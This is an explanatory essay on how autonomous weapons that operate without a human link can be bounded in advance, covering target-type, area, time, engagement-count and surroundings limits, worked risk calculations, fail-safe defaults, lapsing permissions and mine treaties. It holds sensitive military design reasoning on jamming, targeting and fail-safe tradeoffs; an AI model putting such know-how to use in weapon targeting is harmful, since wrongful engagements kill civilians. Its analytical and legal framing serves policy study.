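# Pre-set engagement limits for AI systems that humans cannot control directly

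## Why some systems act without human contact, and what is fixed beforehand

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those tasks. Sensors scan the surroundings, software compares what they pick up with a stored description of a target, and the weapon attacks when the two match. None of this requires modern AI. In 1979 the United States fielded CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that crews anchored to the seabed in deep water. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the sonar ignored surface ships and listened only for submarines, and the capsule would release its torpedo when it detected a hostile one.

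In a war, nobody would have approved the mine's shot or been able to stop it. The protection against sinking the wrong vessel came from people's earlier decisions about where to lay the mine and which sounds should trigger it. Militaries are now interested in using AI to recognise targets under the same arrangement, in places much messier than the deep ocean. How far can such earlier decisions be relied on when nobody is in contact with the weapon?

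An engagement here means one use of force by the system against one target, though soldiers also use the word for the whole chain of steps from detecting something to hitting it. Direct human control means that a person can approve or stop each engagement as it happens.

### Approving, supervising, activating

People who write about these weapons usually describe the human's role in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop approves each engagement, so the system finds a possible target but fires only if a person agrees. A human on the loop watches while the system selects and fires by itself, and can call it off. A human out of the loop activates the weapon and has no further part in what it hits. Approval counts as direct human control, and so does supervision if the supervisor has the time and the connection to intervene, but activation alone does not.

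Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select targets itself. Autonomous weapons that an operator can override are called operator-supervised. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one, and adds that people often use the competing terms interchangeably.

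The semi-autonomous category corresponds only roughly to "human in the loop". It includes fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on their target without further help from whoever launched them. The operator has no control over these missiles after launch, but they count as semi-autonomous because a human chose the target. The Department of Defense is fairly strict about what counts as choosing. An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks and leave the weapon to pick among them, but a weapon instructed to attack tanks of a certain model wherever they turn up is classed as autonomous.

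American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This directive does not require a human in the loop, and it leaves room for weapons that nobody supervises once they are running. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) treats the supposed human-in-the-loop requirement as a myth, and CNAS made the same point four years earlier.

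When a person only activates a weapon, the environment sets it off, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when, or where. Militaries accept this for three reasons, and the evidence for them varies a good deal in strength.

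### The link breaks

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio connection, and both armies in Ukraine jam these all along the front. Ukraine counters the jamming with a function called target lock. The pilot flies by video, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone stores the target's image and stays locked on even if the target moves, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025). If jamming cuts the video or the command channel, the drone keeps steering toward what the pilot marked.

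*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025) describes a strike at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank. The pilot, who uses the call sign Mex, said that without the added guidance "we simply could not hit it". His system also stores object types such as cars and motorcycles, so if he places his mark some way off a car, the software moves it onto the car. By late November 2025, Ukraine had rolled out dozens of such systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones. Russia had also deployed the technology. People in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions.

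A drone can also lose its link to the operator without jamming. The Hornet strike drone communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and in a steep dive the antenna can lose the satellite, cutting the connection in the last moments before impact. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this problem to Business Insider, and the news agency UNIAN relayed his remarks in *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* (August 2026).

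With target lock, the pilot picks the target, so the drone is not strictly an autonomous weapon system. But direct human control ends when the link drops, and if a school bus then pulls up beside the tank, nobody can call the drone off. Letting the drone choose a new target once the link is lost would be a bigger step. The 2012 version of the American directive ruled this out for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. After losing communications, these weapons were allowed to engage only targets that an operator had already selected.

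*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, distinguishes two kinds of "last mile" autonomy. Some weapons are designed to make the final choice of target themselves, within parameters that people have set. Others use autonomy only as a backup if the connection fails. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones hidden in trucks, and some of the drones lost their signal. Ukraine says these drones then followed a route planned in advance, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected targets. That account leaves unclear whether a person had marked each aircraft individually or had only specified what a bomber looks like.

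### There are only seconds to react

Air and missile defence is the oldest and least disputed case. Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 15 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 50 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in about 17. If ten missiles come at once, a person approving each interception separately has five seconds per missile at the lower speed and less than two at the higher speed, with no time left for the interceptors to reach their targets.

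Since the 1980s, the American Patriot system on land and the Aegis system at sea have had automatic modes that select and engage targets while people supervise. CNAS describes these modes as a way to cope with raids that would overwhelm human operators. Operators can quickly take back control, which is particularly important when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

The U.S. Department of Defense treats this use as routine enough to exempt it from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. The exemption covers only operator-supervised systems that engage materiel (equipment, not people) to defend an installation with personnel or a crewed platform against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A related exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. So when attacks most clearly come too fast for human approval, the weapon is also guarding a known place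 and firing mainly at uncrewed targets such as missiles.

Human control can also fail under this kind of pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, dealing with aircraft and gunboats at the same time, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes the mistake to overloaded commanders and suggests that better automated data processing might have prevented it. That suggestion is speculative, and better data processing is different from letting the system fire. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that an engagement is safe because a person approved it.

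More recently, American planners have extended the argument from speed well beyond missile defence. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (Bloomberg, June 2026) reports that the revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 gives "the speed of future warfare" and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons the forces "may" have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". The shortage of time can be calculated for a missile a few kilometres away, but for warfare in general it is a forecast.

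### One operator has too many systems

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli Harpy NG, which hunts enemy radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. A footnote in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes Shelby Smith, who describes such weapons as hovering over an area that a human has designated and striking targets that match specific parameters.

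People can supervise a single munition for nine hours if it has a working link. Supervising twenty, each with its own watcher, would take 180 hours of human attention per sortie, most of it spent looking at empty ground. The weapon's appeal is that it removes the need for this supervision.

Nikita Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics says that autonomy helps against jamming and lets one operator control more drones, which matters to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. Channel 24 reported his remarks in *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь, украинские дроны вышли на новый* (August 2026), along with a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that new technology automates up to 95% of the cycle of intercepting an enemy drone, with the operator designating the target and the system doing the rest. Wood and colleagues expect pilots who command several uncrewed "wingman"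 aircraft from their own cockpit to face greater demands as those aircraft become more numerous and sophisticated. Planners may then come to regard the human as a bottleneck.

Having too few operators to watch all the drones is the weakest of the three grounds for calling direct control infeasible. More operators could watch more drones, but they could not get a signal through to the seabed or slow down a missile. For drones, then, "infeasible" may mean that an army has chosen not to pay for more operators.

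After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small munition meant to find mobile missile launchers without human supervision. It could fly out 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles, and destroy whatever matched its library of approved targets. The tests succeeded, but according to CNAS, the Pentagon's leadership never fielded the weapon because the risk of hitting the wrong thing seemed too high, and seemed to grow with the area and duration of the search. A data link would have let a person check the targets, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

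### What outsiders can and cannot know

Public information on this subject is patchy. The Turkish broadcaster A News noted in November 2026 that the available information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a BBC report from the autumn of 2025, describes a Russian drone examined by Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to the Ukrainian forces. The drone neither sent nor received signals, and he concluded that it could find and attack targets by itself. The missing radio is good evidence that nobody could have stopped the drone in flight, but much weaker evidence that it found its own targets, since it might have been flying to a point entered before launch. Beskrestnov inspected the drone himself and may well be right, but the conclusion rests on his word.

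Ukraine's official position is that a human must take any decision to strike. Its deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC that drones which do the whole job from search to strike did not exist yet, but added that Ukraine had "partly implemented" the capability in some devices. In August 2026 Zhluktenko still described every system on the battlefield as having a human in the loop "to a large extent", which is slightly vague. The Ukrainian firm DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. They have no automatic firing option, for fear of hitting friendly troops, but an employee said, "We can enable it." An observer cannot tell by looking at a gun whether it is supervised or autonomous if the only difference is in the software.

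American practice is also hard to determine. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. However, US targeting doctrine discusses other arrangements. That doctrine is unclassified but unpublished, and the newest public edition dates from 2018.

### The proposal

Under the proposal, a person sets limits before activation, and the machine uses force only within them. Otherwise, it takes a safe action, such as breaking off the attack. The limits may cover the type of target, the area, the time and the number of engagements, among other things. Boulanin and colleagues include such limits among their "controls on the weapon system's parameters of use". They also list controls on the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out of the area, and controls that let a person supervise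 and intervene. They argue for combining all three. People cannot supervise the systems discussed here or intervene in their operation, so only the first two kinds of control remain.

American policy already requires part of this. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. If the link is lost, the weapon cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

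Smith, in a passage quoted by Jensen, suggests that loitering munitions with limits on their range might serve as a model, since they offer some control without human monitoring. The CAPTOR mine would be a more favorable example. CNAS rates its risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low, partly because there were no civilian objects in the waters where it operated and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and would stay away. Those two reasons have little to do with the weapon itself, and neither applies to a drone searching for vehicles near a town.

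The bounds must also satisfy international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which applies to autonomous weapons even though governments have not agreed on binding rules specific to them. Three of its rules matter most. Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians.

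A person who approves each engagement can apply the legal rules to a specific target and location, but a commander who only sets limits must apply the rules in advance to everything the weapon might encounter within the permitted area and time. Boulanin and colleagues argue that IHL then requires enough control to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and to limit them as the law demands.

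## The kinds of limit and what each one bounds

A commander can judge all of a weapon's possible strikes in advance only if strict constraints keep the number of potential outcomes small, according to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, updated March 2026).

The five kinds of engagement limit are meant to restrict the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of engagements, and the surroundings in which the system may engage, for example only where no civilians are present.

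Limits on area, duration and number are own-state limits. The weapon keeps to them by measuring its own position, the time since activation and the number of shots it has fired. Limits on target type and surroundings are outside-world limits, which hold only if someone or something correctly identifies what is there. Telling a tank from a tractor, for example, means interpreting heat, shape or sound, and the interpretation can be wrong.

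The distinction between the two is slightly less clear for area limits. A drone inside its boundary can still fire at something beyond it, so it has to estimate the target's position as well as its own. But this is much easier than telling soldiers from farmers.

### Target type

A person using an ordinary gun or bomb chooses where and when force will land. In a 2019 discussion paper, Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons control, contrasts this with weapons that apply force to a "what". Such a weapon fires wherever and whenever its sensors detect the target profile, the set of sensor readings that the system treats as a target.

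A landmine has about the simplest profile possible. An anti-personnel mine is meant to explode under a person, but its spring can measure only pressure, so the working profile is something like "more than 10 kilograms". Enemy soldiers fit that profile, and so do children, cattle and cars. Fewer things fit the profile of an anti-vehicle mine, which needs more pressure, commonly about 150 kilograms. But Article 36 cites research at Loughborough University which found that a skipping child can easily press down harder than that.

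The profile is therefore "always only an approximation of intent", as Article 36 puts it. How much better sensors narrow the gap between profile and intent varies widely. A torpedo set to detect the acoustic signature of one particular enemy ship will find few other matches, while a munition set to detect the heat of vehicle engines in general will match every running car in the district.

Limiting the type of target reduces the number of things that the weapon can mistake for a target, but it does not protect civilian objects that fit the target profile. The ICRC (2021) warned in an earlier position paper that cars and buses might trigger a weapon meant for military jeeps or personnel carriers. Even if the weapon correctly identifies a military jeep, people nearby may die.

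The ICRC wants governments to confine these weapons to military objectives by nature (objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks and warships) because the legal status of such objects is less likely to change during the attack. They also tend to look and sound less like civilian objects. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of a military submarine, but a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily match a truck full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC would ban all profiles aimed at people.

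A commander also has to know what fits the profile, including things nobody meant to hit. If engineers test an engine-heat profile only on armoured vehicles and then tell the commander that the weapon targets armoured vehicles, the commander will be badly misled about what else it could strike. Article 36 points out that machine learning makes this harder, because people may be unable to work out which features trigger recognition, and an object that wrongly triggers the system may look nothing like the target to a person. A profile that the system revises after activation is worse, because the commander approved a different one. Article 36 suggests prohibiting such profiles.

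### Area and duration

An area limit bounds how many wrong targets the weapon can encounter. It works even when the target profile is bad. A munition confined to an empty strip of desert cannot hit a bus in the next town, even if it recognises buses poorly. The limit does not protect anything inside the boundary.

Two American munitions show how much the size of the area matters. The CBU-105, which the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is an air-dropped dispenser that flies to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle. According to CNAS, one dispenser covers at best an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 square kilometres. LOCAAS, which the Pentagon tested but never fielded, would have searched about 160 square kilometres, more than 2,000 times as much. The two also differ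 in that a person had selected the group of vehicles that the skeets attacked, which is possible only when the area is small enough for the person to know what is in it.

The same skeets would be far more dangerous among civilian vehicles. They detect heat and shape and do not themselves distinguish military from civilian objects, according to a legal commentary by Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen that Article 36 quotes. An attack with them is more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a populated area where civilian vehicles are mixed in.

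A time limit bounds how much the situation can change while the weapon is active, as new vehicles arrive and others change roles. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it is carrying them. After the soldiers get out and the owner drives away, a weapon still searching for that type of vehicle will not detect that its status has changed.

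Limiting the weapon's active time is not quite enough, because the commander's information also ages before activation. A fifteen-minute limit on searching gives little protection if the information about the area is two days old. Article 36 therefore proposes that the human legal judgement be made soon enough before the search to still be relevant. Time in the air need not count against the limit, because a weapon can cross a town with its targeting function switched off and begin searching on the far side. The limits that matter are on where and when it searches for targets.

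A longer duration can also require a larger area. The American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the early 1980s and was never used in combat, flew toward a ship's estimated position. According to CNAS, if it found nothing there, it began a radar search of the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. If the flight takes twice as long, the ship could be anywhere in a circle with four times the area. A commander who limits such a missile to a small search area accepts that it will often miss the ship.

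### Number of engagements

A cap on engagements limits the total damage from one activation. It also prevents one human decision from leading to a long series of attacks. Article 36 argues that a system should not be able to move from one attack to the next unless a person makes a new legal judgement.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. A dispenser with 40 skeets would far exceed that number. The ICRC offers this exemption as one model for limits on autonomous weapons.

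Article 36 concedes that any particular number is somewhat arbitrary. Counting engagements also ignores how much force each one involves. A bullet and a warhead that throws fragments across a market square both count as one. Boulanin and colleagues therefore treat the type and number of munitions together, as parts of what a user needs to know about a weapon's effects.

A cap on each weapon's engagements may also fail to limit the total. Many loitering munitions carry one warhead and destroy themselves in the attack, so each can engage only once, but ten of them over the same village can still hit ten cars. For weapons that armies launch in large numbers, the cap has to cover the whole operation, and if the weapons cannot communicate, the only way to enforce it is to launch fewer.

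### Required surroundings

The strongest of the five limits is the requirement that no civilians be present. If it holds, there are no civilians for the weapon to mistake for a target or to harm when it strikes a real one. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use in 2021 operated in areas where there were no civilians or where soldiers kept them out with barriers, warning signs or exclusion zones. The requirement is fairly easy to meet on the high seas away from shipping lanes, but very hard to meet in a town.

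When a limit requires certain surroundings, someone has to maintain them after launch. An international protocol on landmines requires, for certain mines, a marked and fenced perimeter watched by military personnel. The organisation Article 36 points out that in practice the fence decays or the soldiers have to flee, while the mines keep working. Boulanin and colleagues judge that such measures failed to protect civilians from landmines, and most states went on to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Whether a requirement about surroundings can be maintained depends heavily on area and duration, since a patrol that can keep people out of a fenced compound for an hour can't keep them out of 160 square kilometres overnight.

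Some proposals would have the weapon do the checking instead, holding fire if its sensors detected a civilian or an ambulance near the target. Article 36 objects that the weapon will miss some ambulances, because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings are more or less visible depending on conditions. It also argues that the law presumes people and objects are civilian when there is doubt, while a stored list of protected things would require civilians to resemble something on the list. Finally, it warns that commanders who trust the check may start using the weapon in places they would previously have avoided.

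The idea is more workable in simple settings. Article 36 accepts that a ship's missile defence could usefully stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, since aircraft appear on radar in only a few ways. In harder settings, it suggests that commanders leave the feature out of their estimates of civilian harm. This seems right, because a check that stops fire can lead to more strikes only if someone relies on it to relax another limit.

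A commander can sometimes avoid the recognition problem by doing the recognising beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues mention using a map to program a no-strike list of schools and hospitals into the weapon. The weapon then only has to compare positions, which it does well, rather than recognise a hospital. Choosing an empty stretch of sea applies the same method to a larger area. In both cases, the own-state limit relies on a human judgement about the outside world, which is only as good as the map or the last reconnaissance flight.

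### How the limits depend on one another

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish between controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on its environment and controls through human supervision. Four of the five limits (target type, area, duration and number of engagements) are controls on parameters, a group that also includes fail-safe mechanisms. The fifth, required surroundings, is a control on the environment.

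When one group of limits is weak, Boulanin and colleagues expect the others to make up for it. If an enemy can jam the link to the weapon, the user has to rely more on restricting targets and on fail-safe mechanisms. If the weapon will operate for a long time, it needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area and more control over the surroundings.

Boulanin and colleagues used fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air to ask experts at a 2019 workshop in Stockholm how far pre-set limits can go when nobody can supervise. They concluded that no single combination of measures suits every case and that most foreseeable situations call for measures from all three groups. They left a narrow exception for weapons aimed at objects, where control over the weapon and its surroundings might give enough certainty that no protected person or object is at risk. They saw no such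 exception for weapons aimed at people, because a soldier can surrender, or a civilian stop fighting, at any moment. These are expert judgements about invented cases rather than test results, but they fit the record of the weapons that militaries have trusted without supervision, such as the CAPTOR mine.

This grouping counts both elapsed time and target type as parameters of the weapon, but a timer almost never fails in the way that a recognition system does. The difference matters for unsupervised weapons because two missions with the same number of limits can have very different protection, depending on how many of those limits rely on recognition.

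### An invented example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the limits interact. A weapon spends one hour searching 10 square kilometres for military vehicles. The area contains 4 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and 20 more enter the area during the hour. The misidentification rate, q, is the probability that the weapon mistakes a given civilian vehicle for a target. Here it is 0.005, or one in 200.

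Expected wrongful engagements = (non-targets present + arrivals per hour × hours) × q

The weapon examines 60 civilian vehicles, 40 present at the start and 20 that arrive later. If the chance q of wrongly engaging each one is 0.005, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 60 × 0.005 = 0.3, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^60, or about 26%.

Now the commander halves the area, which we assume also halves the arrival rate, and cuts the time to 15 minutes. The weapon will examine the 20 vehicles already there and an average of 2.5 arrivals. The expected number of wrongful engagements falls to about 0.11, and the chance of at least one falls to about 11%.

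| Area | Time | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 1 hour | 60 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 5 km² | 1 hour | 30 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 10 km² | 15 minutes | 45 | 0.23 | 20% |
| 5 km² | 15 minutes | 22.5 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 10 km² | 9 hours | 220 | 1.10 | 67% |

In this example, halving the area reduces the risk more than cutting the time to a quarter. A time limit only excludes vehicles that arrive later. If the weapon examines all 40 vehicles already present, they alone create an 18% chance of an error, and no time limit can bring the risk below that. On a busy road with few parked cars, the time limit would matter more. If the weapon searched for nine hours, the maximum endurance of the Harpy NG, a wrongful engagement would be more likely than not.

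Suppose the commander also allows only one engagement. The worst outcome is now one civilian vehicle hit instead of several. But if there is no genuine target in the area, the chance of that first error remains 26%, because the cap takes effect only after the weapon has fired. The cap removes only the roughly 4% chance of two or more errors. If the weapon meets a genuine target first, it uses its one engagement there and cannot go on to attack a civilian vehicle. If there is exactly one such target, and the weapon always recognises it and is equally likely to meet it at any stage of the search, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle falls to about 14%. A commander who does not know whether the target is there cannot count on this reduction.

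A requirement that no civilians be present would reduce the sum to zero if it were met. The target profile affects the sum through q, and a worse value of q raises every figure in the table.

The calculation also assumes that the weapon examines each vehicle once and that its errors are independent, so mistaking one van doesn't make it more or less likely to mistake the next. Independence is often doubtful. If half the vans in the district are the same model and that model resembles a military vehicle, the weapon may mistake all of them. In the extreme case, where it gets either every vehicle right or every vehicle wrong, the expected number of wrongful engagements is still 0.3, but it now comes from a 0.5% chance of attacking all 60. The cap is much more valuable here than in the independent case, because it reduces a possible 60 wrongful engagements to one.

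### The cost of tight limits

Tighter limits make a weapon less likely to find its target. Suppose the hypothetical area contains one enemy vehicle, equally likely to be anywhere in it. Halving the search area then halves the chance of finding the vehicle. The commander may well respond by sending a second weapon to search the other half for 15 minutes. The expected number of wrongful engagements from the two searches is 0.23, the same as for one weapon searching the whole area for 15 minutes. Splitting the area reduces that number only if someone reassesses the situation before the second launch and is prepared to cancel it.

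Some weapons are designed to search a wide area. If LOCAAS had been confined to an area small enough for a commander to know thoroughly, there would usually have been no missile launcher in it to find. Article 36 notes that a weapon with a narrow target profile may also miss a genuine target, because the sensor readings do not match the profile closely enough. A looser profile matches more genuine targets but also more of everything else, so it requires stricter control over where the weapon operates.

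These drawbacks put pressure on commanders to widen the limits. Commanders find out when a launcher escapes, but rarely when a smaller search area has spared a bus. In 2021 the ICRC expected that, without international rules, future weapons might cover wider areas for longer, carry out multiple strikes, attack a greater variety of objects, and operate in towns. Its recent paper describes a trend toward loosening the constraints on where armies may use these weapons and against what. The ICRC is campaigning for a treaty, and much of its evidence is military interest and investment, which is weaker evidence than a record of commanders relaxing limits. Limits can be easy to relax, though, because area, duration and number can be settings that someone enters before launch, and the same person can enter larger ones the next day unless a superior has fixed the maximum.

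## What the system does when a limit is reached or contact is lost

When a loitering munition reaches its time limit, it has to stop attacking, but it is still in the air with a live warhead, so someone has to choose beforehand what it will do next. This preset action is called a fail-safe default. A system takes it without orders when it reaches a limit, loses contact or develops a fault.

A fail-safe default needs no message, unlike a remote stop command, which a person has to send and the weapon has to receive. A stop command fails if jamming has cut the link, or if the operator is dead or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. While the link works, though, the stop command is more useful, because a person can react to things the weapon cannot recognise.

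Engineers call a system fail-operational if it is built to carry on with its task after something breaks. The usual example is an airliner that can keep flying after losing an engine. Ukrainian drones with target lock are also fail-operational, since they keep steering toward the marked target after jamming cuts the link. One weapon can be fail-operational in some functions and fail-safe in others. For example, a drone that loses contact might disarm its warhead but keep flying under control to protect the people below.

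The American rule requires the weapon to end the engagement or get further input from an operator, but it does not specify where the weapon goes afterwards. A default response also depends on an onboard system detecting the trigger, so it may never start if nobody thought to monitor for the problem.

### Comparing the defaults

| Default | What it needs | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | A firing circuit that stays off without a current permission | Leaves people undefended if they were relying on the weapon |
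| Return | Navigation, working controls, enough fuel or battery | Carries a live warhead over people and back to friendly troops |
| Wait | Endurance and somewhere to wait | Prolongs the danger while the commander's information ages |
| Deactivate | A way to disable the weapon for good, such as a battery that runs flat | Leaves explosives for civilians to find and equipment for the enemy to recover |
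| Self-destruct | A working fuze and detonator | Injures anyone nearby, and leaves a dud if it fails |

Holding fire is the simplest default, because the weapon only has to refrain from firing. A weapon that flies also needs a second default, because it will eventually run out of power and come down. A drone, for example, could disarm its warhead and land in a field chosen before launch.

Returning home can be unsafe because it depends on equipment that may already have failed. A jammer that blocks the command link may also block satellite navigation. If the original fault was in the drone's estimate of its own position, the drone would have to navigate home using that faulty estimate.

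Waiting is reasonable for short interruptions. But if contact returns after an hour, the permission to attack is based on what the commander knew an hour ago, so requiring a new permission would be safer than restoring the old one.

An enemy can also capture a weapon that waits or deactivates. In September 2026 Iran captured a Dive-LD, an uncrewed submersible made by Anduril for the US Navy. Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, considers the loss significant but adds that the Dive-LD's designers meant it to be put at risk in contested waters. A navy that can accept losing a vehicle has less reason to fit it with an explosive charge to prevent its capture.

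Self-destruction avoids capture and, when it works, leaves nothing for a child to pick up. But it is an explosion, and people nearby don't know when it will come. In March 2026, CBS News reported on images from Iranian state media showing what weapons experts identified as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, which aircraft scatter. CBS could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned that vehicles other than tanks might set off the mines and that the mines have a self-destruct setting. OSMP, an online archive of munition photographs, notes that this type has three settings for the delay, and a farmer who finds one in his field doesn't know which setting applies.

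### Permission that runs out

Designers can make a permission to attack last until someone revokes it, or make it expire after a fixed period unless someone renews it. The second kind works like the pedal a train driver has to keep pressing to stop the brakes from coming on.

While the communication link works, a weapon with revocable permission to engage behaves the same as one whose permission expires after ten minutes unless renewed. If the link fails, the first weapon stays dangerous until its fuel or ammunition runs out, because the order to stop cannot reach it. The second becomes inactive within ten minutes, whether the cause was jamming, a damaged antenna or the operator's death, and nobody has to diagnose the problem.

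This holds only if renewal involves a human judgement. If software at the ground station sends renewals automatically, they show only that the radio works. The weapon also needs a reliable clock, and it should treat a stopped clock as an expired permission. An enemy must not be able to forge the renewal signal.

The drawback of a permission that lapses without renewal is that jamming can disarm the weapon. Suppose a ground station sends one renewal a minute, and jamming blocks 80% of them at random. A ten-minute permission lapses if ten renewals in a row fail to arrive, and the chance of this happening at least once in an hour's flight is about 79%. With a thirty-minute permission, the chance of a lapse is less than 1%, but the weapon may stay active for thirty minutes after the last contact instead of ten. Real jamming tends to come in long stretches rather than at random, which makes the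 longer permission less robust than these figures suggest. An army that jams heavily would therefore push its opponent toward longer permissions, which leave weapons dangerous for longer after contact ends.

In an area with no contact at all, permission cannot be renewed, so the permission given at launch has to cover the whole mission and becomes an ordinary time limit. That may be tolerable for a munition that searches for fifteen minutes. A seabed mine like CAPTOR would be nearly useless with a ten-minute permission, and an expiry date months away would provide little protection. In such cases safety has to come from something else, mainly the choice of location.

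### When holding fire can kill the crew

When a ship is under missile attack, its defence system may have no safe default. Suppose the system is limited to eight engagements and ten missiles arrive, or a fault cuts the operator's console off from the launcher when a missile is less than a minute away. Sailors may die if the system holds fire, but if it carries on firing, it may hit something that isn't a missile.

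Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. A missile that gets through kills 40 sailors on average, and the only other thing the radar contact could be is an airliner with 200 people on board. The interceptor is equally likely to bring down either. If *p* is the probability that the contact is a missile, firing leads to fewer expected deaths only when

*p* × 40 > (1 − *p*) × 200

which means when *p* is above about 83%. If the alternative is a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, the threshold drops to about 5%. Commanders and courts would not decide the matter by counting deaths alone, and the law presumes that a doubtful object is civilian. But the calculation does show that the right default depends heavily on what else is flying nearby, which the designer of the system cannot know. The captain can know some of it, and can choose the default for a particular stretch of sea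 and change it when the ship gets near an air route.

Several factors also narrow the dilemma. A ship's operators are on board, so they can still reach the system if a console breaks, whereas jamming can cut off a distant drone from its operators. Decoys and electronic jamming can keep working after the guns stop, with little risk to airliners. If the vessel has no crew, holding fire endangers only the vessel.

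For a loitering munition, holding fire is usually the easy choice. An enemy vehicle survives and the army loses one munition. Sometimes soldiers die as a result, for example when they are under attack and waiting for the munition to destroy a gun. More often the army can send another munition later. Most of the remaining danger comes from the live warhead, so a munition that holds fire must also disarm or destroy it. The history of mines and submunitions gives some idea of how well weapons disarm or destroy themselves.

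### What the law of mines requires

In 1907, governments agreed on fail-safe defaults for weapons at sea. According to the US State Department's published text, Hague Convention VIII prohibits unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. This is a time-limited permission that starts to run out when control is lost. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, which is in effect an area limit with a default for when it is crossed. Torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

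The convention allows an anchored mine to remain live as long as it stays in place. It only requires governments to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time and, if nobody is watching the mines any more, to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. Countries that did not yet have suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The rules also applied only if every country in the war had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, finds that for this reason the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war, though it has influenced customary law. The convention is therefore good evidence that governments accepted the principle early, but not that the mechanisms worked.

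Numbers came in 1996, with *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, the treaty's official record, listed 106 parties in 2025. The protocol defines several ways for a mine to end its own working life:

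- Self-destruction, in which an automatic mechanism destroys the mine.
- Self-neutralization, in which a mechanism makes the mine inoperable.
- Self-deactivation, in which a part that the mine needs, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly.

Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must have a self-destruction mechanism and a self-deactivation back-up. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the back-up, no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

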